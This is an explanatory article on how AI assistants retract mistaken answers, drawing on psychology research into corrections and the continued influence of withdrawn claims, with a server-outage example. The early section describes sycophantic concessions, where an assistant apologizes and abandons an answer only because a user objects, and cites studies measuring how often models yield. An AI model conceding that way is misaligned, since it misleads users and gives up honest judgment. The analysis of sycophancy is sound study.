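# How AI systems should retract errors: the evidence on corrections and their lingering effects

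## What counts as a retraction, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A retraction is a statement in which a source withdraws its own earlier claim. Newspapers and scientific journals have long issued them. AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, now issue them too, usually during a conversation and often because a user has objected. Psychologists have studied the effects of retractions for decades, and their main finding is that a claim often continues to influence people's reasoning after they learn it is false. Most of this evidence comes from people reading messages attributed to other people, so how far it applies to users of AI assistants is partly an open question.

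### The certificate and the disk

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant why a company's server went down overnight. The assistant answers that the server's security certificate, the credential that proves its identity to other machines, had expired. The engineer drafts an incident report based on this answer and recommends automatic certificate renewal. Then the server's logs show that a disk failed.

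A correction is any message saying that an earlier claim was wrong, whoever sends it, so a colleague who writes "the certificate was fine, it was the disk" has issued one. Only the assistant can retract the claim, because the assistant made it. An explicit retraction names the claim and says plainly that it was wrong: "I said that an expired certificate caused the outage. That was wrong. The logs show a failed disk." A hedged retraction only lowers confidence in the claim: "The certificate explanation may not be entirely accurate." The assistant might also change its answer silently, by explaining in its next reply how to replace the disk without mentioning the certificate. This is not a retraction, because although the new answer is right, the engineer gets no sign that the recommendation in the draft has lost its basis.

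Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define a language model's retraction as the immediate acknowledgment that an answer is wrong or fails the user's requirements, whether or not a correct answer follows. "The certificate had not expired after all, and I don't know what caused the outage" would qualify. They distinguish this from self-correction, which aims at a correct final answer. They also count only acknowledgments that a model makes without prompting, which is too narrow for ordinary conversation, where the user often points out the error first. Psychologists use the word differently. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, use "retraction" for any simple negation, whoever issues it, and "refutation" for a correction that explains why the claim was false.

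A concession is an assistant's admission, after a user objects, that its earlier answer was wrong. Suppose an assistant tells two engineers that an expired certificate caused a problem. One engineer pastes in the log entry that records a disk failure. The other, who was responsible for renewing the certificate and has not looked at the logs, writes only "That can't be right." The assistant gives both the same reply: "You're right, I apologize. The certificate was not the cause." The first concession is honest because the log entry is a reason to think the answer was wrong. The second is sycophantic because only the user's displeasure prompted it, and the assistant would have apologized even if the certificate really had expired.

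The wording of a concession does not settle which kind it is. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a test with three conditions: the user must express a belief or preference, the response must move toward it, and in doing so the model must give up independent judgment or appropriate correction. Warmth, politeness, and genuine agreement do not count as sycophancy. The second engineer's concession is sycophantic even though the disk did fail, because the test does not require the answer to be false.

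Causes are hard to observe, so researchers often sort concessions by outcome. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a correct to an incorrect answer regressive and the opposite change progressive. A concession can be progressive by outcome but sycophantic by cause, as the second engineer's was. How rarely a model gives way is also a poor test of its judgment. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 yielded to a user's suggestion much less often than Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also revised its answer much less often when a more credible source made the suggestion, even where revision was warranted (27% against 98%). Distinguishing stubbornness from good judgment requires testing the model on questions it got wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the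 answer when the reply is too short for a model to finish reasoning, and like separate tendencies when it is long enough.

### The warehouse fire

Whether an explicit retraction would repair the engineer's reasoning is a separate question. The best-known evidence on it comes from experiments published in 1994 by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan. The experiments used a story about a fire from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, and they became the model for later research.

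Participants read a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back. An early message reported that the fire had started in the wiring of a closet. In the next, a police investigator named Lucas passed on reports that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Other messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. In a second message, Lucas then said the closet had been empty before the fire. Because both messages came from Lucas, the second was a retraction in the strict sense and not merely a correction.

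After reading, participants wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts in the story, and ten more asked for inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" or why an insurer might refuse a claim. The last two checked whether participants had noticed any correction. A coder who did not know which version each person had read counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas or on careless storage.

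Researchers need two comparison groups to interpret this count. One group reads the claim without a correction, which shows how much the uncorrected claim influences people. The other never reads the claim (in the fire story, these participants learn from the start that the closet was empty), which shows how many similar answers people give anyway. A fully effective retraction would lower the count to this second group's level. Researchers treat any excess over that level as the continued influence effect, which is the tendency of a claim to keep shaping people's reasoning after they have been told it is false.

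In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) ran the test on 64 students. Those who never heard of paint and gas gave an average of 1.3 answers that fitted careless storage. The average was 3.5 for those who read the retraction several messages after the claim and 4.0 for those who read it in the next message, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Forgetting the correction does not explain the result, because all of the delayed group and 91% of the immediate group recalled it, and the pattern held when the researchers left out those who did not.

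In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) added the group with an uncorrected claim and varied what came with the correction. In one experiment, 81 students each read one of four versions, two of which included gasoline-soaked rags as evidence of arson. The averages per person were as follows.

| What participants read | Inferences consistent with paint and gas | Direct references to paint and gas |
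|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty throughout, evidence of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bare retraction had almost no effect, although 95% of the people who read it remembered it. Arson served as an alternative explanation, which is a replacement account that fills the gap left by a withdrawn claim. It reduced the number of inferences but didn't stop people from mentioning the paint and gas. In another experiment in the same paper, with 61 students, the results depended heavily on how people were asked. Across the three groups, only 13% named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, but 64.5% referred to them somewhere in their answers without any sign of doubt.

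These are small samples of students reading one invented story with nothing at stake. The basic result has held up better than its size. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the fire story online in four experiments. Participants kept citing the withdrawn cause in all four, but a plain correction significantly reduced those citations in only two. People who read about the paint and gas only in the correction also cited them about as often as people who read the claim and then its correction. Some of these citations may therefore reflect memory of a vivid detail rather than a belief that people failed to revise. Still, the separation between memory and reasoning is not limited to this story, since *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) also describes people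 relying on retracted information when they remember the retraction well.

Applied to the server example, the finding suggests that an engineer might answer "a disk" when asked what failed and still leave the certificate recommendation in the report. This is an extrapolation, because the fire experiments involved neither an AI system nor a reader who had already built their own work on the claim.

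### Four aims

A retraction can evidently succeed by one measure and fail by another, so it helps to keep its aims apart.

The most modest aim of a retraction is to change what people say they believe. If someone asks the engineer what caused the outage, the engineer should say it was the disk. This is easy to measure, and most of the warehouse readers would have passed such a test.

Changing later inferences and decisions is harder and usually matters more. The company loses little if the engineer misremembers a cause, but it loses more if it buys certificate software while a second disk wears out. Ecker and colleagues report that corrected misinformation can still affect how much people will pay for a product and how likely they are to promote a social media post.

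The third aim is for trust to end up at the level the source deserves. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 participants talked to a chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew, from an expert chatbot or from a web page. Belief in the claim fell about equally in all three groups, but Drew's average trustworthiness rating on a seven-point scale was 5.59 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when the expert did and 4.76 when the web page did. Changing a belief and keeping trust are thus separate outcomes. However, the ratings don't show how much trust Drew deserved. If an assistant guesses at the causes of outages and is often wrong, the engineer should come away trusting it less, and a retraction that prevented this would have done harm.

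Finally, a retraction should reach everyone who used the claim. The engineer may have sent the draft to a manager, and a colleague may have copied its first paragraph into the company's records, where another AI system later reads it. An admission in the original chat reaches none of them. Even if later writers stop endorsing the error, they may still spread it, because an article that repeats a claim to doubt it still supplies the claim to the next writer. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a study of language models that write articles from earlier published articles, found that complete statements of a false claim can increase while explicit endorsement of it falls, though the effect varied across facts and models.

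### How an assistant's position differs from a newspaper's

A newspaper prints a correction for a large and mostly unknown readership, many of whom will never see it. An assistant writes to one person, who is usually still there, and it can reply within seconds. It can also ask what the engineer has done with the certificate claim and point out the recommendation that depended on that claim. In most cases it can't contact anyone else, so only the engineer can tell the manager about the correction.

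The assistant's error also stays in the conversation, and a language model normally generates each new reply from all the preceding text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context pollution" for errors that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one of its examples, a user asked for code using one data-analysis method and later switched to another, and the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the old code. An explicit correction does not fully prevent such carryover. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine open models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the odds of predicting the overridden day rather than the correct one were roughly 1.8 to 10 times higher than after a control text that mentioned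 the overridden day for a different event. The sentences were templates and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems. Still, the result resembles the warehouse fire closely enough to suggest that a retraction needs to influence both the user and the model's later replies. Ding concludes that adding a correction to the text works less well than removing the error from it.

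An editor can investigate a complaint before printing anything, but an assistant usually answers the complainant on the spot. *Pigeonholing* (2026) points out that a user may not recognize the assistant's error, or may be the source of an error that the assistant then builds on. An engineer may say "That can't be right" after reading the logs or merely out of dislike for the certificate explanation, but only the logs give the assistant a reason to retract.

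## Why does a withdrawn claim keep influencing people?

The engineer who leaves the certificate recommendation in the report still remembers the correction and knows that a disk failed. Psychologists' two main explanations for this kind of lapse concern what people do with a correction when they read it and what comes to mind later. Other researchers argue that people sometimes have good reason to hold on to a withdrawn claim. Three economists have also shown that retractions can fail to remove all of a claim's influence even when people have nothing to remember and nobody to distrust. None of these researchers tested an AI assistant, so applying their results to one requires a further inference.

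### A gap in the story, or a lapse of memory

According to the model-updating account, someone who reads about the warehouse fire combines the thirteen messages into a single picture of the event, which psychologists call a situation model or mental model. Removing the paint and gas from that picture leaves the smoke and explosions without a cause. In *Did he or didn’t he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) write that this gap causes discomfort, so people may prefer a complete but false account to a correct but incomplete one. Those who do then answer later questions from a model that still contains the paint and gas.

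On the selective-retrieval account, the failure happens later, during recall. The reader has stored both the claim and its retraction. A question about the explosions automatically brings the paint and gas to mind, but remembering the retraction takes deliberate effort. If that effort fails, the reader recalls only the claim. This account is consistent with the warehouse experiments, even though nearly everyone in them could recall the retraction. They recalled it when asked about corrections, but may still not have thought of it when asked why an insurer might refuse a claim.

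The accounts lead to different predictions. If people go wrong while reading the correction, a withdrawn claim should persist most when it explains a lot about the event, and a replacement cause should weaken it, as the evidence of arson did. Reminding readers of the original claim as they read the correction should also help, because it makes them notice the conflict. The eye-tracking study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that these reminders did help. If people go wrong while answering, a claim should persist more when it is familiar and when they remember its withdrawal poorly. Researchers have found these patterns too. The accounts are compatible, and most of this evidence is indirect. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026), Hey, Schaper and Bayen note that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the mental models that the first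 account depends on.

### The waterworks experiment

Hey and colleagues recruited 435 people in Britain, aged 18 to 32, to read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. In the third paragraph, one reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping chemical waste. In the sixth, another reporter corrected this, saying there was no evidence against the company and that its factory met all standards. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of getting things wrong.

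After each of the two statements, participants answered nine questions about the causes and likely consequences of the shutdown, such as the health risk of drinking the water. Raters who did not know which group an answer came from scored how strongly it agreed with the accusation. These scores served as a measure of each participant's situation model before and after the correction. Participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, before rating their agreement with the accusation and with conclusions that followed from it.

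The experiment varied when people learned about the reporters. Half read a description of each reporter just before that reporter's statement. The other half read it only after they had read the statement and answered the nine questions. By the final test, everyone had known for at least 45 minutes whether each reporter was credible. This knowledge should have affected both groups if continued influence arises when people retrieve what they have read, but only the first group if it arises while they build their picture of the event.

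Among participants in the early half, a credible accuser raised later agreement with the accusation, and a credible corrector lowered it by about the same amount. Among the others, neither reporter's credibility made a detectable difference. In both halves, people whose answers still reflected the accusation just after the correction tended to agree with it more at the end.

This is good evidence that what happens during reading matters, and retrieval alone can't easily explain it. It is weaker evidence that situation models explain everything. In the early half, the measured models accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility on the final ratings, but only about a quarter of the effect of the corrector's credibility. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants also kept a separate memory of how credible the corrector was. Participants' models from before the correction also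 predicted their final ratings about as well as their updated models did. The researchers infer that readers made a new model without erasing the old one, which comes close to the retrieval account's assumption that both are in memory. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* makes a similar point, that original information may stay accessible after a reader has successfully taken in the update.

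The design has other limits. It used one story, and the nine questions may have led people to build fuller mental models of it than they normally would. Everyone read the accusation, so the study could test what strengthened or weakened its influence but not measure how large that influence was. Participants in the late half may also have forgotten who the reporters were, though the researchers think this unlikely.

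Earlier attempts to decide between the accounts had conflicting results. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) describes two studies. In the first, a brain-imaging study, regions that help integrate information showed unusual activity when people read retractions but not when they later answered questions, which favored model updating. A follow-up study found no difference during reading and pointed to retrieval instead.

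People tend to treat a change of place as the start of a new event, and they find it harder to recall information from before the change. Sanderson and colleagues then used this tendency in a behavioral test. Half of 112 students read a claim in one room and its retraction in another, which was furnished to look as different as possible. If people must connect a retraction with the claim to update their model, moving should have made the retraction less effective, but it made no difference. In a second experiment, where participants moved between virtual places, moving reduced reliance on the claim, perhaps because it made the retraction easier to retrieve. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that both processes contribute. People often revise their picture of an event incompletely, and even when they revise it well, the earlier picture can return.

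### Reasons to doubt a retraction

Both accounts treat continued influence as a mistake. Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) point out in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that this assumption has tended to be implicit in theories of the effect. A correction is testimony, and readers have to decide how far to believe it.

Suppose a reader of the waterworks story starts out thinking the company is as likely to be guilty as innocent. The accuser seems reliable enough to raise the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. An independent corrector who seems equally reliable would bring the odds back to 1:1. But if the reader finds the corrector less convincing, and the correction only halves the odds, the odds end at 2:1, or 67%. This reader would show continued influence without making any error.

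When the original source retracts a claim, readers may also doubt the retraction. If the investigator was wrong about the closet once, he may be wrong again, and a reader may wonder why anyone reported cans of paint in an empty closet. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* models such cases with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of several statements depend on one another. Continued influence can be rational in such a network, depending on how reliable the two sources are and whether one depends on the other. Connor Desai and colleagues found that many participants accepted the assumptions that make it rational, but very few could carry out the complex update that the model requires. Some continued influence may therefore be justified, but people do not usually arrive at it by correct calculation.

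*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence that many readers don't fully believe corrections. Participants read an invented article about a German hospital's COVID-19 death or recovery rates. Half then read a message, under the large heading "Correction", in which authorities declared the article's claims incorrect. Everyone rated the truth of the article from −5 (certainly not true) to 5 (certainly true). In the first of two studies, the average rating was −0.18 among people who had seen the correction and 0.28 among those who had not. The gap was much wider in the second study (−1.43 against 1.76), but even there the average reader of the correction was far from certain that the article was false.

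Disbelief also seems to matter for what people later infer. *Vaccination against misinformation* tested whether advance warnings reduce continued influence. When the retraction came from a source that was either expert or trustworthy, but not both, people's belief in the false claim predicted their later inferences, but their belief in the retraction did not. When the source was both, neither belief predicted their inferences. Experiments that count every reference to a withdrawn claim as a failure of memory or updating therefore probably include some people who considered the correction and rejected it.

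Users of AI assistants may have especially good reason to doubt a retraction, because the same system made both the claim and the retraction, often minutes apart and with equal confidence. If the system also tends to withdraw correct answers when someone objects, a sensible user would give its retractions less weight.

### The truth ball

To test whether retractions have a weakness specific to them, researchers need a case in which they can calculate exactly what effect a retraction should have. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis designed one using colored balls in *Retractions*, a 2021 working paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* later accepted.

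In each round, a computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and adds it to a box with four "noise balls", two of each color. Participants see the color of a ball drawn from the box and then returned to it, but they aren't told whether it was the truth ball. After each draw, they state the probability that the truth ball is yellow, and more accurate answers earn them more money on average. After two draws, they see either another draw or a check on one of the earlier draws, chosen at random. The check reveals whether that draw was the truth ball. If it was a noise ball, the check is a retraction.

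If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls in the box are yellow, and if it is blue, two are. A yellow draw is therefore 3:2 evidence for yellow and should raise a participant's belief that the truth ball is yellow from 50% to 60%. Suppose a participant sees a yellow ball and then a blue one, and then learns that the blue draw was noise. Their belief should be 60%, as if they had seen only the yellow ball. It should also be 60% if they instead see a second yellow ball, because that draw cancels the blue one. Gonçalves and colleagues could therefore compare beliefs after a retraction both with beliefs before the withdrawn evidence appeared and with beliefs after new evidence of equal weight.

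The computer's random choice of which draw to check matters. If the computer had picked only noise balls, each retraction would have made the remaining draws more credible, and a perfectly rational participant might have seemed to show continued influence. Outside the laboratory, checks often target likely errors in this way, because people usually investigate claims they already suspect.

Among the 366 people in the main version, retractions fell short in both comparisons. A new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average, and a retraction moved them 3.7 points less than an equivalent draw. After a retraction, beliefs also stayed 3.2 points from where they would have been without the withdrawn draw. The main analysis used log-odds, a scale on which evidence of a given strength should always move a belief by the same amount. On that scale, the shortfall was 0.603, about 55% of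 the 1.081 effect of a new draw.

The "one-third less" figure from the working-paper stage is too low. The shortfall is about half in both Gonçalves and colleagues' June 2024 draft and the accepted version.

Suppose the engineer thinks it 50% likely that a certificate caused the outage, and the assistant's claim that it did counts as 2:1 evidence. The claim raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. A retraction that removed the claim's whole effect would return the engineer to 50%. One that removed only part of it would leave the engineer with the following beliefs.

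| Share of the update that the retraction undoes (in log-odds) | Remaining odds | Remaining belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2:1 | 67% |
| Half | 1.41:1 | 59% |
| Two-thirds | 1.26:1 | 56% |
| All | 1:1 | 50% |

The accepted results correspond roughly to the 59% row and the older figure to the 56% row. This comparison is an illustration, not a forecast, because the experiment used weaker evidence and a much simpler question.

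The result is important because the usual explanations mostly don't apply. Participants didn't have to remember the earlier draws, which stayed on the screen. There was no story in which a withdrawn ball could leave a gap, and no source with a motive to mislead. People weren't defending an opinion they had already stated, because the shortfall was just as large when they were asked for their beliefs only at the end of each round. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs, doesn't explain the result either, because participants showed that bias with new draws but the opposite with retractions.

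Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this lingering influence to the complexity of retractions. A new blue ball is evidence about the truth ball by itself, but to use the news that an earlier draw was noise, people must combine it with the color of that draw and work out what to believe without it. Participants behaved as if this extra step was hard. Compared with an equivalent new draw, a retraction left their answers 1.1 points further from the correct one, took them up to 10% longer and made their answers more variable. The shortfall fell to 35–40% when the retraction concerned the latest draw, because they could return to their previous answer. After a retraction, they also learned less from the next draw.

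These patterns fit the explanation well but don't prove it. The researchers preregistered the comparison between retractions and new evidence, but added the formal hypothesis about complexity later. Whatever makes retractions difficult, participants barely noticed it, since their confidence fell by only about 2 points out of 100 after a retraction. Telling them outright that a noise ball was uninformative and that they should ignore it brought no statistically significant improvement.

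An engineer who learns that the certificate claim was wrong faces a longer version of the same task. A log entry showing a failed disk directly identifies a cause, but the retraction requires the engineer to go back through the report and decide which sentences depended on the claim. This presumably gets harder the more they have written since.

### Where the effect is weak or missing

Studies don't always find continued influence. In the doctoral thesis *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Connor Desai (2018) tested several invented news stories and found the effect in some but not others. Connor Desai concluded that the evidence is based on a small set of stories that don't resemble the situations where people usually encounter false claims. This is a good reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, although the ball experiment shows that retractions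 can fall short even without a story.

The two hospital studies, with 403 and 437 participants, found no continued influence on average. Van Huijstee and colleagues compared people's ratings of the hospital before they read anything with their ratings at the end. Among those who read a correction, the article's overall effect was close to zero, but this average combined lingering influence from the negative claim with a reversal for the positive one. People who had read that the hospital had the highest death rates still rated it lower than at the start. People who had read that it had the best recovery rates also ended up rating it lower than at the start. The researchers call this reversal a backfire effect, a term others usually reserve for a correction that strengthens belief in the false claim.

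They attribute the difference to the greater weight that people give to negative information. A simpler explanation is also possible, because general impressions of the hospital fell by about the same amount whether the corrected story was bad or good news. On a scale from −5 to 5, they fell by 0.47 points after the bad news and 0.53 after the good news in the first study, and by 0.82 and 0.80 in the second. Any association with a false story may have damaged the hospital's reputation, or people may simply have given lower ratings the second time. Neither study had a group that rated the hospital twice without reading an article about it, so the results cannot separate these possibilities from lasting belief in the bad news.

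Evidence about impressions of people is similarly mixed. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 300 Americans, who read 27 statements about the behavior of a man named John. Most were dull, but one was damning. Some participants later read an explicit retraction of the damning statement. When the statement was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, or that he cut down his neighbors' beloved tree, the retraction restored people's opinion of him to about the level of a group that had never read it. When the statement was that he kicked his dog in the head, about a fifth of the damage to his likability remained. The combined results of the three experiments did not establish either that an effect remained after a retraction or that any remaining effect was negligible.

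One possible reason, under the model-updating account, is that a list of unrelated acts has no chain of causes for a retraction to break. But the researchers had added a detail to each list that the damning statement would explain, such as a visit to a marriage therapist, and this did not reliably produce the effect. They also cite studies in which a retracted claim did keep harming someone's reputation, for instance when it concerned a politician from the opposing party or a patient's psychiatric diagnosis. Those claims may have fitted what people already believed. The effect on impressions may also be too small for studies of the usual size to detect consistently.

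## How well do corrections work, and what makes them work better?

People who read a correction usually believe the false claim less than people who don't read one, but more than people who never came across the claim. Researchers have used each of these findings to answer whether corrections work, and in 2025 they disagreed in *Nature Human Behaviour* about how to combine them. They agree more about what improves a correction. Explaining what really happened helps a good deal, and whether the myth or the fact comes first hardly matters. Nearly all the evidence comes from people reading invented news reports or explanations of common myths, so we have to infer how it applies to AI assistants.

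### Two ways to score a correction

In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiment with the arson evidence, people who read the uncorrected claim gave an average of 4.32 inferences consistent with paint and gas, against 2.10 for people who never read it. The claim was therefore worth about 2.2 inferences per person. The bare retraction removed 0.18 of these and left 2.04, while the retraction that came with evidence of arson removed 1.72 and left 0.50. (The comparison is rough for the bare retraction, because the 2.10 group also read about arson.)

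The correction effect is the amount of a false claim's influence that a correction removes, measured by comparing people who read only the claim with people who also read its correction. The persistence effect is the continued influence that remains, measured by comparing people who read both with people who read neither. An experiment can measure both effects only if it includes all three groups or questions the same people before the claim, after the claim and after the correction.

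Many experiments measure only the correction effect or only the persistence effect. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, of the University of Pennsylvania, collected experiments on false claims about science. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) reports that 45% of these experiments measured only the correction effect, 27% only the persistence effect, and 28% both. One team can therefore report that corrections work, and another that misinformation survives them, even when their results agree.

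### What the averages show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Because experiments use different scales, researchers first convert each result to a common unit. In research on corrections, this is usually d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If a correction has an effect of d = 0.39, about 65% of the people who read it believe the claim less than the average person who didn't, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Some researchers instead report a correlation, r, which can be converted to d with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) when the two groups are the same size.

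Estimates of the correction effect vary widely. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracín and two colleagues put it at d = 1.14 to 1.33, which is very large. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 results and found r = .35, or a d of about 0.75.

How well a correction works depends partly on the claim. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a larger effect on claims researchers had invented (r = .48, or a d of about 1.1) than on claims already in circulation (r = .14, or a d of about 0.3). People have no stake in a fictional fire they learned of ten minutes ago and have heard about it nowhere else, whereas a political claim may have been part of their thinking for years. Consistent with this, corrections of political claims had a smaller effect (r = .15) than corrections of health claims (r = .27). An assistant's wrong diagnosis of a server is new to the user,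 like an invented claim, but it has real consequences, so neither the .48 nor the .14 is a safe guide to how well a retraction of it would work.

The persistence effect is smaller than the fire experiments suggest. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found r = –.05 (d of about 0.10). The minus sign means that the claim still influenced people after they read a correction. The result was barely statistically significant (p = .045). An average this small fits the evidence that some stories produce continued influence and others don't, and it may hide large effects in particular cases.

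### The dispute over pooling

In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections of false claims about science. They wrote in the abstract that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful", as quoted in *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, a preprint criticizing the meta-analysis. The average effect across 205 results from 74 studies was d = 0.19, not significantly different from zero. Chan and Albarracín later found coding mistakes, and in their corrected version the average across 245 results from 75 studies is d = 0.11, still not significant.

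*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the preprint, attributes the null result to the way Chan and Albarracín pooled two different measures. They gave the persistence effects a minus sign and combined them with the correction effects. In *Meaningless Means #4*, on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) compares this to judging a diet. If someone wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, averaging the five pounds lost with the five-pound shortfall, counted as negative, gives zero, even though the diet had an effect.

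A pooled effect near zero suggests that a typical correction removes about half of the claim's influence. Let U be the average belief of people who read only the claim, C the average of those who also read a correction, and N the average of those who read neither. The correction effect is U − C, and the persistence effect with its sign reversed is −(C − N), so the average of the two is (U + N − 2C)/2. This average is zero when C is exactly halfway between U and N, and negative when the correction does nothing, because C then equals U. Chan and Albarracín used a more elaborate statistical model than a simple average, but Simmons calculated that both methods give almost the same number.

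Chan and Albarracín's response to Simmons gives the corrected estimates separately.

| Measure | Estimate (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Persistence effect, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.55 to −0.12 |
| Both combined ("debunking effect") | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

Chan and Albarracín replied that they had never claimed corrections do nothing. By "debunking" they meant eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it, and their main aim was to study what makes corrections more or less effective. Pooling the correction and persistence effects let them use experiments that measured only one of the two. They argued that pooling also reduced publication bias, the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. Results showing failed corrections seemed to be missing from the correction effects, and results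 showing little persistence seemed to be missing from the persistence effects, but the combined set looked more balanced.

This last argument is a good reason to suspect that both 0.39 and 0.34 are too high. It is a weaker reason to rely on the pooled figure, because two sets of results that lean in opposite directions can look balanced when combined even if neither is accurate. Chan and Albarracín are more convincing when they say that the correction effect alone gives an incomplete picture, and that a small drop in belief may not change what people do.

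The two sides also disagreed about how other researchers had used the result. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis, or 35%, used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín rechecked the same papers and accepted only six. They rejected, for example, a paper whose author called debunking "rarely effective at best", because the author had referred to the debunking effect and not the correction effect. Few readers would know that the terms differ. Albarracín herself co-wrote a 2025 chapter stating that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance". The recount is therefore weak evidence against the complaint that the pooled measure misleads people.

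The pooled result also depends on the method. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main findings from the original data and code, but the effect became significant when they used other standard methods. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including the separate ones, because the experiments differ so much. Still, the direction of both effects is well supported. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also concludes that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them.

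### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

For some years, many researchers feared that corrections could backfire and strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to remove. In 2005, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tried to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. Conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more strongly than before. This became the best-known example of a worldview backfire effect, in which a correction threatens something that people care about and they defend it.

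Corrections were also thought to backfire by making false claims more familiar. People tend to believe statements they have seen before, and a correction usually repeats the claim it denies. In an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, people read a flyer that set out myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts, and their attitudes toward the vaccine had become more negative. On this basis, experts advised journalists and teachers to repeat false claims as little as possible. Full Fact's *Does the “backfire effect” exist* notes that people often took the effect to mean that fact-checks were useless or even harmful.

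Neither effect has replicated well. When Nyhan and Reifler tried the Iraq correction again in 2006, conservatives' beliefs moved toward the facts. The researchers suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then. *Processing political misinformation*, which recounts this history, also reports two experiments on claims associated with Donald Trump. In both, people believed the false claims less after reading an explanation than before. Flynn and Li, in *The elusive backfire effect*, summarize experiments by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter in which people were more likely to update their beliefs in response to new facts than to argue against those facts.

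The evidence for familiarity backfire was weak from the start. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes the unpublished flyer study as the only clear demonstration of the effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 experiment that had reported backfire from a comparison of vaccine myths and facts, but did not reproduce the effect. The researchers added a version that labeled the myths as false but gave no facts, which should have made backfire especially likely. They also measured beliefs before the correction, just after it and a week later, and used several questions for each belief where the original had used one.

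The number of questions matters because answers to a single question vary a good deal by chance, and some of that variation can look like a belief growing stronger. *Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) describes a continuing debate over whether backfire exists, since recent studies had failed to find it even under conditions that should theoretically favor it. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, Nyhan (2024) now directs readers to his own article, which argues that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last.

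A narrower worry is that a correction can introduce a false idea to people who haven't seen the original claim. If the engineer's manager reads "the outage was not caused by an expired certificate" before opening the draft report, the idea of a certificate problem comes from the correction itself. An experiment by Autry and Duarte gave this worry some support. People who read that a car in a story "was not blue", when nobody had said it was, relied on the idea of a blue car more than people who read nothing about its color. The effect was not significant in their second experiment, which used a wider range of material.

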